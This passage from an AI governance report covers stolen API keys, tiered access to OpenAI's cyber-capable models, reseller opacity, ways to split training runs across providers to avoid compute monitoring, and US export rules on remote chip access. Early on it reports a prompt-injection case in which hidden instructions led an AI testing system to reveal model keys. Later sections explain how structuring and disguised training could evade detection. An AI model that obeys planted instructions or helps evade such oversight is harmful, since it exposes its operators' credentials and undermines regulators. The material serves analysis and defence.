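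A criminal with a stolen API key can use a model for free, sell the key, and avoid being identified, since the provider's records point to the key's owner. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media organisations for a month using only stolen keys. The activist had written a program that searched public software packages for keys left inside them. The program then switched between the working keys so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

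Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks and attacked other organisations with it, including a French retail chain. One member had downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys. Anthropic says the thieves took the keys from its customers and never broke into its own systems.

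These attacks continued because nobody had noticed the theft or deleted the key. Deleting the key may not be enough if the thief controls the owner's cloud account. Anthropic reports that the criminals create new cloud keys inside victims' accounts, which lets them continue after the victim replaces the old ones. In one break-in, they went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

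Some thieves want access to a particular model more than free computing. A Russian-speaking criminal hid instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system would read, and the system revealed its keys for several developers' models. The same person then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic, again the only source for these cases, says every attempt to reach that model failed.

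### Who can use GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities

Someone repairing a program and someone attacking it both benefit from finding its flaws, and they may send a model the same request. Under tiered access, the provider gives everyone a cautious version of the model and lets approved customers use more of its abilities. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced a trial of this approach with GPT-5.3-Codex.

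GPT-6 Astra made the restrictions more important. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed its cyber abilities as "Critical", meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In OpenAI's tests, the public version refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Because the model does not refuse every such prompt, OpenAI also uses classifiers and later review.

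OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has two approved tiers above standard access. OpenAI set them out like this at the end of November 2026:

| Model | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
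| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and log in with a physical security key, a small device that holds a secret nobody can copy. OpenAI doesn't accept a login credential stored on a phone in place of the key. Users who turn off the extra account security can lose their approval and have to prove their identity again.

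Red is for businesses. A company describes its security work and planned use, and then Persona, an outside verification firm, runs a "know your business" check, a KYC check on a company. OpenAI makes its own assessment before deciding. The company must enforce single sign-on, so employees log in through its own identity system, and its administrators choose which staff or projects get access. By default, programs that use GPT-6 Cyber must send requests from network addresses on an approved list, which would stop many thieves because a copied key wouldn't work from their own computers.

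Approval depends on who the customer is and what it plans to do, so it can't establish who owns each system the customer later tests. Instead, customers have to agree to test only systems they own or have permission to test. The GTG-1002 hackers also claimed their work was authorised, and Claude had no evidence beyond that claim. A Daybreak applicant, however, has given OpenAI a verified name, which makes it easier to hold someone responsible for a false claim.

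OpenAI's onboarding guide doesn't list everything OpenAI records about approved users. Each API request has an ID, which support staff ask for along with the time and project, so OpenAI can presumably trace a request at least to a project. Approved users don't automatically get zero data retention. A company that has arranged it separately generally has to set up Private Safety Processing before its programs can use GPT-6 Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, mainly to catch unauthorised actions by the model itself.

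The restrictions have lasted longer than OpenAI first suggested. On 1 September, it expected to start with a small group of testers and then extend Astra's advanced cyber functions to Blue users. Three months later, Blue users outside Red-approved organisations still had the standard version. An independent researcher who defends open-source software therefore can't get the same help from Astra as a large security company, even if she has good reasons for needing it.

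### Resellers and ambiguous requests

Resellers make it hard for a provider to tell who sent a request. Anthropic investigated an account that had been used to help write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. One customer had spent about an hour on the application, but the account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

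Some people whose requests reach a provider don't know they are using its model. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had silently passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. One of these requests came from engineers building a case management system for police in China. An investigator who judged an account by such requests could easily mistake a customer of the company relaying them for the account's owner.

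OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell or relay their access. It can look for signs of this, such as one key being used for many kinds of work, but a large company's normal use may look similar.

Providers can't always detect harm by reading requests, even when they know the customer. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and these personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companionship app. The studio deceived its users through what it told them, which did not appear in any single conversation.

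Biology is harder still because the researchers may have more than one purpose. Anthropic described two researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins, work that could lead to either painkillers or weapons. Its classifier let most of the work through because it was designed mainly to stop novices from making known biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts because the researchers were in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. It concluded that trusted user programmes were the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities.

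### Customers wrongly refused or suspended

In August 2026 some individual Daybreak users lost access because of a fault in OpenAI's verification process. OpenAI apologised and asked them to reapply, but didn't promise to restore their approval. One user reported in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, having been approved for over a month before becoming ineligible. According to the user, support staff said they couldn't restore the earlier result or change the new one. Outsiders can't check whether the second decision was correct, but the user had no obvious way to challenge it.

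OpenAI's identity check for organisations that use its API has a similar rule. The check can fail if a document is blurred or expired, or if a selfie doesn't match, and staff can't override the result, according to OpenAI. Customers who fail keep their existing access.

Classifiers can also interrupt approved work. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no apparent connection to cybersecurity, but it didn't estimate how often. A researcher can easily rephrase a refused question, but a company whose product depends on a suspended account may lose its service for days. A provider could limit this harm by restricting only the suspicious key or project while it investigates, unless the evidence points to the whole company.

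Stricter identity checks would exclude some honest people and still admit some criminals. The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked AI companies also ran fake verification pages for other online services. Victims completed a genuine identity check through these pages, and the criminal captured the verified session. The criminal also wrote programs that opened accounts in bulk on exchanges and marketplaces and got past their automated identity checks.

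### Open-weight models on rented chips

Someone banned by every developer can still run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on rented GPUs. The model's developer then has no account to close and cannot read the requests, and the GPU provider sees only that a customer is running inference. The user can also leave out the misuse classifiers and fine-tune the model to refuse less.

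Zhipu's behaviour suggests that people choose models by how well protected they are. Anthropic reports that Zhipu's staff tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to two models they judged less protected, an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. An attacker who wanted to avoid safeguards altogether would have good reason to prefer an open-weight model, if it was capable enough.

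Distillation could make such models more capable. Anthropic argues that a copied model doesn't inherit the original's safeguards, and says its experiments showed that copying general reasoning can increase dangerous abilities even if the copied exchanges hardly mention those abilities. It has a commercial interest in this argument, and it didn't publish the experiments with its September report. But several of the companies it accuses of distillation release open-weight models, so models with any copied abilities could run on rented GPUs anywhere.

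A GPU provider would most likely hear about this kind of misuse from a victim who had traced an attack to one of the provider's network addresses. The provider could then close the tenant's account and hand over the name and payment details it had collected. It would have no record of what the tenant had asked the model to do unless the tenant had left files behind.

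## Adding up one customer's use across sites and providers

A GPU provider can measure everything a tenant uses on the provider's machines, but nothing the tenant rents elsewhere. This rarely matters for billing, but a legal threshold on the compute used to train a model applies to the whole training run, wherever it took place. If a developer uses several providers, somebody has to collect the providers' figures and add them up.

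Developers may have ordinary reasons to use several providers, such as price or a shortage of chips. Splitting work between providers becomes structuring when the aim is to stay below a threshold. The term comes from banking, where criminals split a large payment into smaller ones that banks don't have to report.

### One run divided among providers

Suppose a law made each provider report any customer that used more than 10^26 FLOP for training. California's law for AI developers uses the same figure (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). The table shows two invented training runs, each divided equally and lasting 90 days on H100s at 40% of their peak rate.

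| Number of providers | What each sees of a run of 10^27 FLOP | What each sees of a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^27 FLOP on 325,000 GPUs; reports it | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP on 49,000 GPUs; reports it |
| 2 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 163,000 GPUs; reports it | 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP on 24,000 GPUs; no report |
| 5 | 2 × 10^26 FLOP on 65,000 GPUs; reports it | 3 × 10^25 FLOP on 9,800 GPUs; no report |
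| 12 | 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP on 27,000 GPUs; no report | 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP on 4,100 GPUs; no report |

A customer with 27,000 GPUs would pay a provider over $100 million at two dollars per GPU-hour, so no provider would overlook that customer. But each of the twelve providers would see a customer who had stayed within the limit, and none would know that the customer was also using the other eleven.

### Providers as record keepers, verifiers and enforcers

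In 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed that governments use compute providers to help enforce rules on AI developers, much as they use banks against money laundering. Besides protecting customers' models from theft, a provider would have three roles:

- As a record keeper, it stores who rented which hardware and for how long. It doesn't have to analyse the records, but investigators can use them after an incident.
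- As a verifier, it checks what customers tell it. If a developer says its GPU-hours went into several small models, the provider checks whether the pattern of use fits that account.
- As an enforcer, it can slow down or cut off a customer. It might also refuse to start a large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

Heim and colleagues keep the last two roles separate. A government might order a provider to cut off a customer because of intelligence the provider never saw, and a violation the provider found might lead only to a fine.

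A company with many data centres can add up a customer's use fairly easily, because it holds all the records. Heim and colleagues accept that a run divided among several companies is much harder to detect, but argue that such runs are likely to be rare. Each new generation of models generally needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If a government sets the threshold just above today's models, a next-generation run will be about ten times the threshold, and the developer will need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. Finding that many with enough chips would be difficult, especially without being noticed.

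This works for the larger run in the table but not the smaller one, which needs only two providers. Judging by recent models, a tenfold increase is also too much to count on. Rahman cites Epoch AI's estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, about a threefold increase. A developer whose next run was three times the threshold could avoid reports by splitting it across four providers.

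The number of large providers has probably also grown. Heim and colleagues listed nine of the most notable in 2024: Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta, Oracle, Alibaba, Tencent and Google. Meta used most of its computing capacity itself. CoreWeave wasn't on the list, but by November 2026 it had over 300 times the power of Isambard-AI, so a share of 27,000 GPUs might take up only 2% of its capacity. Many other providers are much smaller. The 42 on the GPU.net marketplace advertise an average of under 3,000 GPUs each, too few to host a twelfth of the smaller run.

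How many providers a developer could use depends on how it divides the work. If the providers take turns, each passing a partly trained model to the next, each needs a full-size cluster for a short time. For the larger run, that would be 325,000 GPUs for about a week, which few companies could supply. If the providers all work at once, each needs only 27,000 GPUs for three months, but their data centres must keep exchanging results over links much slower than those inside a cluster. The ten-provider argument therefore depends partly on how well AI training works over slow links.

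### Recent results from training over slow links

In ordinary training, all the chips combine their results after every step. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the copies are merged. This greatly reduces data traffic between sites, but the copies diverge between merges, which can make the finished model worse.

The largest published run of this kind that Rahman found used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. It produced a model with 72 billion parameters, trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who could join or leave freely. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that the model was broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in one place. The run used about a twentieth of the compute set as the EU threshold and less than a hundredth of the compute estimated for GPT-5.

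Google has used a related method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions. The model did as well on standard tests as one trained in a single data centre, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The links between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, compared with the 400 or more that Rahman gives for connections inside a modern data centre.

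*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a less successful test, which trained a small model across three scientific supercomputers with different hardware and queues. The model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next piece of text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for training in one place (lower is better). Communication added only 6% to the work, and no training data was lost when sites dropped out. For now, the method's main benefit is that a research group can combine several small allocations into one run. Each centre's accounts would then show only part of a legitimate project.

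Practical problems remain even where the training method works. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) points to firewalls and incompatible software at institutions that no single operator controls. Hardware failures are another problem. *Agora* (2026) cites Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of faulty GPUs or memory. A developer using twelve providers would have to handle such failures with twelve support teams, none of which could see the whole run.

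Rahman's simulation suggests that developers could exceed existing legal thresholds using only sites too small to fall under any proposed monitoring rule, though at a much higher cost. Rahman thinks the extra cost is enough to deter developers at present. The simulation extrapolates from experiments on models with at most 16 billion parameters, so its results for the largest models are uncertain.

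Large developers also have a legitimate reason to divide their training, which is to keep a run going when chips fail. This is the main subject of *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the paper on Google's method. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, a single tightly connected run was productive 40% of the time, compared with 86% when the chips were divided into 16 groups. If the method becomes common, data passing between training sites will be weaker evidence of structuring.

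### How structuring might be detected

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to find divided runs without reading customers' code. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host the largest training runs, that these companies know their customers, and that they report large workloads to each other or a central body. The method works like this:

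1. Each provider asks whether a workload is training. If the customer doesn't say it is, the provider compares its total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its machines with set limits. Exceeding all three counts as training, and exceeding one or two as potential training.
2. The limit on total operations is far below the legal threshold, so that the records include small pieces of a large run. For a threshold of 10^26, Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24.
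3. Whoever holds the combined records adds up each customer's workloads that ran one after another.
4. They also add up workloads that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
5. They mark the customer for inspection if the combined total passes the legal threshold, or if the combined rate would be fast enough to train a leading model within three or four years.

The rate test follows from Seferis and Fist's assumption that a developer will want its model within 18 months, because a model that takes much longer will be out of date when it is finished. They would therefore count detection as a success if it forced a secret run to take three years.

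At that pace, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 2,700 H100s at 40% of peak. Every share in the table uses more chips than that, so each provider could flag its customer without seeing anyone else's records. But a limit that low would probably also flag many companies only running finished models. A developer willing to work more slowly would use compute at a lower rate at each provider, and finding its run would still depend on combining the records.

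Rahman and Tajdari argue that this defence fails if customers can disguise training from the provider hosting it. Seferis and Fist think disguise is less of a problem, because a customer can add fake activity to a training job but can't remove the arithmetic the job needs. A big enough job will therefore exceed the limits however it is disguised. This is convincing, but exceeding the limits shows only that the customer could have been training. A popular chatbot would exceed them too, and the kind of classifier needed to tell the two apart missed many of the hardest disguises in published tests.

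A very large run may still be detected if some providers miss their shares. If only five of the twelve providers recognised their shares of the larger run as training, the combined total would be 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, still well over the threshold. For the smaller run, the total would be 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, so only the rate test would mark the customer for inspection. If all twelve providers used the same classifier, a disguise that worked on one might well work on the others.

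The test for data exchange is also weaker than it first appears. Seferis and Fist would set the limit by multiplying the size of the model by the number of updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude to be safe. For a model of 500 billion parameters stored in two bytes each, one full copy is a terabyte. With 100,000 updates, the limit might start at 100,000 terabytes and come down to 100 terabytes. A provider that meters traffic would easily notice that much data, but an honest customer might move as much when copying in a collection of videos. Seferis and Fist hope the regular timing of the model's data exchanges would distinguish them from such transfers.

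They concede that their method fails if sites can train almost independently, for example by training different parts of a model separately and joining them at the end. The largest models in the published experiments they cited had only about a billion parameters. Covenant-72B was far larger, though still much smaller than the leading models, so their conclusion is now less secure.

### Ways to join the records

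The physics grids already add up jobs from more than a hundred sites, but those sites cooperate and their users have little reason to hide. Doing the same across GPU clouds is harder because the providers compete with one another, and a customer who is splitting up a run to avoid detection will try to look like several customers.

Suppose Yulan Robotics, the invented Shenzhen company that secretly owns Kestrel Vision, wants to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Kestrel uses 5 × 10^25 at one provider, and a second subsidiary uses 4 × 10^25 at another. The remaining 3 × 10^25 comes from a third provider through a reseller. The table compares four ways to join the records of this use.

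| Method | What is disclosed | Who receives it | Effect of Yulan's subsidiaries and reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government register | Customers' names, amounts and dates | The regulator | It can link the subsidiaries if it has ownership records, but needs the reseller's customer list |
| Shared customer identifier | Amounts and dates under a code number | A central body; whoever issues the numbers also knows the names | The subsidiaries have different numbers unless a whole corporate group shares one; the reseller's number hides its customers |
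| Exchange among providers | Names, amounts and perhaps ownership files | Competing providers | They may spot a common owner by comparing files, but the third provider may know only the reseller |
| Private matching | Which customers two providers share, or only whether a combined total passes the threshold | The providers, and possibly a regulator | Different company names don't match, and neither does the reseller's |

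A government register has the best chance of uncovering shell companies, because officials can compare it with tax and company records and order a reseller to name its customers. It would also give the government a detailed picture of the country's AI industry. If providers reported every workload above 10^24 FLOP, the register would include anyone who spent more than about $1.4 million on a workload, at two dollars per H100-hour, which is far more companies than the few that train the largest models.

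Foreign customers make a register harder to agree on. Heim and colleagues point out that the European Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. They suggest that an American provider could instead report an allied country's customers to that country's government, which would share some information with the US government. This might work between allies, but the United States and China seem unlikely to rely on it.

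Seferis and Fist prefer identifiers to legal names. But so few customers operate at this scale that anyone who follows the industry could probably guess which company had just rented 100,000 GPUs. Mistakes in the identifiers would also be serious. A duplicated identifier on LUMI logged one person in as another, and a duplicate here would add one company's training to another's total.

Providers could begin exchanging information about customers without a new law. Heim and colleagues found that providers already share customer information with other companies to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk. Sharing details of training runs is more sensitive, because a provider that knows a rival's customer urgently needs more GPUs can charge that customer more. Heim and colleagues warn that such an exchange could also break competition law.

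Heim and colleagues therefore call for a way to exchange information that protects customers' privacy. Private matching is an established technique that might do this. Between two providers, a simple version works as follows:

1. Each provider scrambles its customers' identifiers with its own secret key and sends the scrambled list to the other.
2. Each scrambles the list it receives with its own key as well. The order of scrambling makes no difference, so a customer on both lists ends up with the same doubly scrambled code.
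3. They compare the codes. A match reveals a shared customer, while the other entries remain unreadable.

A longer calculation can also add the amounts and reveal only whether the total passes the threshold. Twelve providers working in pairs would need 66 comparisons, so a joint calculation would be more practical. The providers must write identifiers in exactly the same way, or a customer they share won't match. A provider could cheat by adding a company it doesn't serve to its list to find out whether a rival serves it.

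All four methods depend on what the providers already know about their customers. In the example, linking Yulan's two subsidiaries gives only 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Adding the reseller's records brings the total to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but only if someone discovers that the reseller's customer belongs to Yulan. Requiring resellers to identify their customers, and recording every customer's ultimate parent company, would probably help more than choosing the best of the four methods.

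### Chips that no provider rents out

Joining cloud records can't find training on a developer's own undeclared chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold aren't dangerous. If developers could train dangerous models across many small clusters, governments might limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or monitor smaller clusters, which would be more intrusive and involve many more owners.

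Governments could also ask internet companies to look for suspicious traffic between sites. Rahman expects this to fail against a capable developer, because most traffic is encrypted and the volumes need not be unusual. A cloud provider is better placed to do this because it can meter each tenant's traffic separately and already knows which machines the tenant is using.

Rahman has more confidence in a register of AI chips, combined with inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. Training over slow links wastes computing power, so a hidden run that relies on them needs more chips than an ordinary one. A register makes it harder to obtain that many chips secretly. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips. They warn against exempting small sites, since several with around 5,000 chips each could work together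 on a large run.

A chip register shows who owns the chips, but not who has used them or for what. If an owner rented its chips to Yulan, inspectors would still need the owner's job records and a way to match them with other providers' records.

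## Legal duties on providers and export controls on remote access

A data centre in Tokyo may now need the US government's permission to rent AI chips to Yulan Robotics, the invented Shenzhen company, even though the chips never move. A US export rule in force since 19 November 2026 can require this if the chips come under US export controls, as NVIDIA's do. Earlier US rules mostly dealt with where a chip went and who received it.

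### Renting computation before the 2026 rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, took the view in January 2009 that renting out computing power wasn't an export. It repeated this view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", in a passage WilmerHale quotes. A company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could therefore use one in another country over the internet.

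The government's first plan, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) explains that foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had the same duty, and that both would have had to identify beneficial owners. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* defined these owners as Egan and Heim's scheme does, so it could have missed Yulan's founder just as easily.

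The proposal was based on two executive orders, 13984 from 2021 and 14110 from 2023. The government revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, and the proposal seems never to have become a final rule.

Congress considered a more direct approach in the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law by 18 November, when WilmerHale published its analysis. It will lapse unless the Senate passes it before the present Congress ends in January 2027. Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, was therefore premature in writing after the House vote that US controls were no longer limited by geography.

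Meanwhile, the controls on chips themselves had become confusing. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but in May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster* (2025) concluded that once BIS formally rescinded the rule, no US export control would restrict renting computing power.

Providers did have some warning that BIS disapproved. In the same month, it issued a policy statement about supplying chips to cloud companies that would train models for Chinese firms. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), BIS said this raised a red flag for possible use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

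### Evidence of Chinese companies renting abroad

The best public evidence is the Carnegie Endowment's finding that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied on chips in Southeast Asia. Trade figures fit this account. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips as the US tightened its controls on sales to China. It attributes this to demand moving from China to nearby data centres, which could sell the computing back to Chinese companies.

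Import figures can't show how much of this was renting. National Law Review says some chips were probably diverted into China, and others presumably served local companies or the regional customers of American cloud providers.

The rule also appeared days after a scandal over Megaspeed, an NVIDIA customer that the US government reportedly wanted to put on a restricted list (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026, citing TechCrunch). The scandal might help explain the rule's timing, but it is poor evidence of how much computing Chinese companies rented.

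### Who needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), controls chips and the servers that contain them. A company needs a licence to send them to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from certain countries access to a "significant volume" of computing. BIS sets the threshold at 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the chips' total processing performance.

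The requirement applies to exports from the United States, shipments between foreign countries, and any "transfer (in-country)". Such a transfer can be a change in the use of chips already installed, which is how the rule applies to providers. If the Tokyo data centre bought its chips lawfully for Japanese customers and later rents enough of them to Yulan, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer. WilmerHale points out that the data centre needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips, and that American companies' foreign data centres are not exempt.

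A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Kestrel Vision, in Singapore, is covered because of its ultimate parent, Yulan.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a wider group than BIS's text does, one that includes companies located in those countries or controlled by individuals there. Under BIS's text, a German company's office in Shanghai seems to fall outside the licence requirement, and so does a Singapore company that one person in Shenzhen owns directly rather than through a parent company. The data centre's customer checks must still cover that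 person's ownership. According to National Law Review, BIS wants this information so that companies can't avoid the rule by restructuring.

The wording is less clear for research machines. BIS's introduction to the rule sometimes refers to "companies" and sometimes to "an entity". A Chinese university is certainly an entity but not obviously a company, so a European supercomputing centre would probably want legal advice before giving one a large share of its machine.

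The rule also covers computing that reaches a Chinese company through somebody else. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) gives three situations from BIS's introduction to the rule, in which the data centre's customer trains a model for a covered company, takes part in such training, or provides models to such a company. The third could include a Singapore start-up that runs its own chatbot on rented chips and has a Chinese business among its subscribers. The data centre would have to ask about the start-up's customers as well as its owners.

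### Twelve million TPP in chips

TPP combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 can perform 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. It performs 8-bit operations twice as fast, but the bit length is half as long, so the result is the same. The limit therefore falls between two numbers of H100s:

- 757 chips have a combined TPP of 11,984,824, which is under the limit.
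- 758 chips have a combined TPP of 12,000,656, which is over it.

National Law Review worked out the equivalents for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP of each | Number needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |

A covered company would exceed the limit with access to only about a seventh of the Isambard-AI cluster. That many GPUs would draw less than a megawatt, whereas in its May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. That allowance applied to shipments and the new limit applies to access, so they are not directly comparable, but WilmerHale expects the new limit to affect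 more companies.

A provider has to count access across "linked data centers" as well as within each building. Sites are linked if they are connected, even just digitally, so that they can share resources, balance workloads and copy data. If Kestrel rented 400 H100s in a cloud company's Tokyo data centre and 400 in its linked Osaka one, the total would be 12.7 million TPP. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to covered customers from the rest.

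Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule doesn't clearly resolve whether a provider must add up the access of unrelated covered companies. If it must, two Chinese start-ups with 400 H100s each would put their provider over the limit, although each has little more than half of it. A cautious provider would add up their access.

### Capacity and use

The 12 million limit caps how much hardware a customer can use, but not how much arithmetic the customer does with it. A covered company using 758 H100s for a year at 40% utilisation would perform 758 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 31,536,000 × 0.4, or about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is just below the European threshold of 10^25, which the company would pass after about 386 days. A run the size of GPT-5's, as estimated by Epoch AI, would take about seven years.

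Because the limit takes no account of time, a patient customer can do far more computing than a customer who needs a licence. The two in this table are invented:

| Access | Aggregate TPP | Time used | FLOP at 40% utilisation | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s | 11.1 million | Three years | 2.6 × 10^25 | No |
| 10,000 H100s | 158 million | One day | 3.4 × 10^23 | Yes |

The first customer does more than 75 times as much computing. This may matter less than it seems if the aim is to stop Chinese companies training leading models, since three years is too slow to keep up with other developers. A capacity limit also suits an export rule, because the seller has to decide before the chips arrive whether it needs a licence. There is no use to measure at that point, but the seller can ask how many chips the data centre has promised to covered customers.

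To comply with this limit, a provider needs to know the largest number of chips that its covered customers could use at once, which GPU-hours don't show. A bill for 100,000 GPU-hours in a 30-day month could mean 139 chips running throughout or 1,389 chips running for three days. If the chips were H100s, only the second would exceed the limit. The maximum is easy to work out if customers have reserved particular servers, but harder on a shared machine, where a user who normally takes four GPUs might be entitled to ask for thousands. The provider could set a cap in its scheduler and keep records showing that the cap worked. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects companies to need a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers.

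### When a data centre will not answer

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. The new rule also lets BIS presume that a seller knows about a forbidden use if the data centre won't supply enough information. Suppose a server maker wants to ship 1,000 H100s to the Tokyo data centre:

1. The server maker asks how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China or another covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls them.
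2. It finds out how much computing covered companies have there or will have. On the rule's wording, the total matters even if the new chips are for somebody else, so a data centre already over the limit could need a licence for a small extra shipment.
3. If the data centre refuses to answer, or can't, the server maker has to resolve the problem before shipping. Otherwise BIS can presume that it knew of a forbidden use.
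4. If the answers are satisfactory and the total is below the limit, it can ship without a licence under this control. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that it must warn the data centre that a later change to restricted use will need BIS's authorisation. It must also tell the data centre to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance.
5. If the data centre later takes on Kestrel with 2,000 H100s, or 31.7 million TPP, the data centre itself must get a licence.

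A seller can benefit from not asking questions when a rule depends on what it knows, and the presumption addresses this weakness. The presumption also gives a data centre a commercial reason to check its customers, because the data centre can't easily buy more chips without records to show. But a data centre can answer every question honestly and still be wrong. If Kestrel has hidden Yulan's ownership, the server maker will receive a complete file that lists no Chinese parent.

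Privacy law or a confidentiality clause could also stop an honest provider from disclosing who owns a customer, and the rule treats inability to answer the same as refusal. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle a data centre to the information it now needs, so it may have to renegotiate them.

### Existing customers and the 90-day deadline

Many foreign data centres already had Chinese customers when the rule took effect. Those that were providing a significant volume of computing to covered companies before the rule was published, and want to continue, must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, and not just apply for one. BIS will decide applications case by case, so a provider that applies promptly could still have to choose between cutting off a customer and continuing without a licence.

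The penalty for missing it is vague. BIS says such data centres may "face future export restrictions", and WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift. The rule also doesn't define a significant volume for this purpose, though BIS appears to mean the same 12 million TPP. Companies can send BIS comments until 19 January 2027, but the rule applies in the meantime.

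There is one exception, for "commercial recommender systems". A company designs and uses these exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as the next video in a social media feed. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. BIS argues that recommenders don't pose the same threat to national security. The chip exporter must still report the arrangement to BIS.

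The exception depends on what the chips are doing, which providers find hardest to check. Recommender systems also need training, and none of the published telemetry classifiers tried to distinguish that from training a chatbot. If a Chinese social media company ranked videos during the day and trained a language model on the same chips at night, it would no longer be using them exclusively for recommendations, but the provider might not be able to tell.

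### BIS's reading of its 2023 rule

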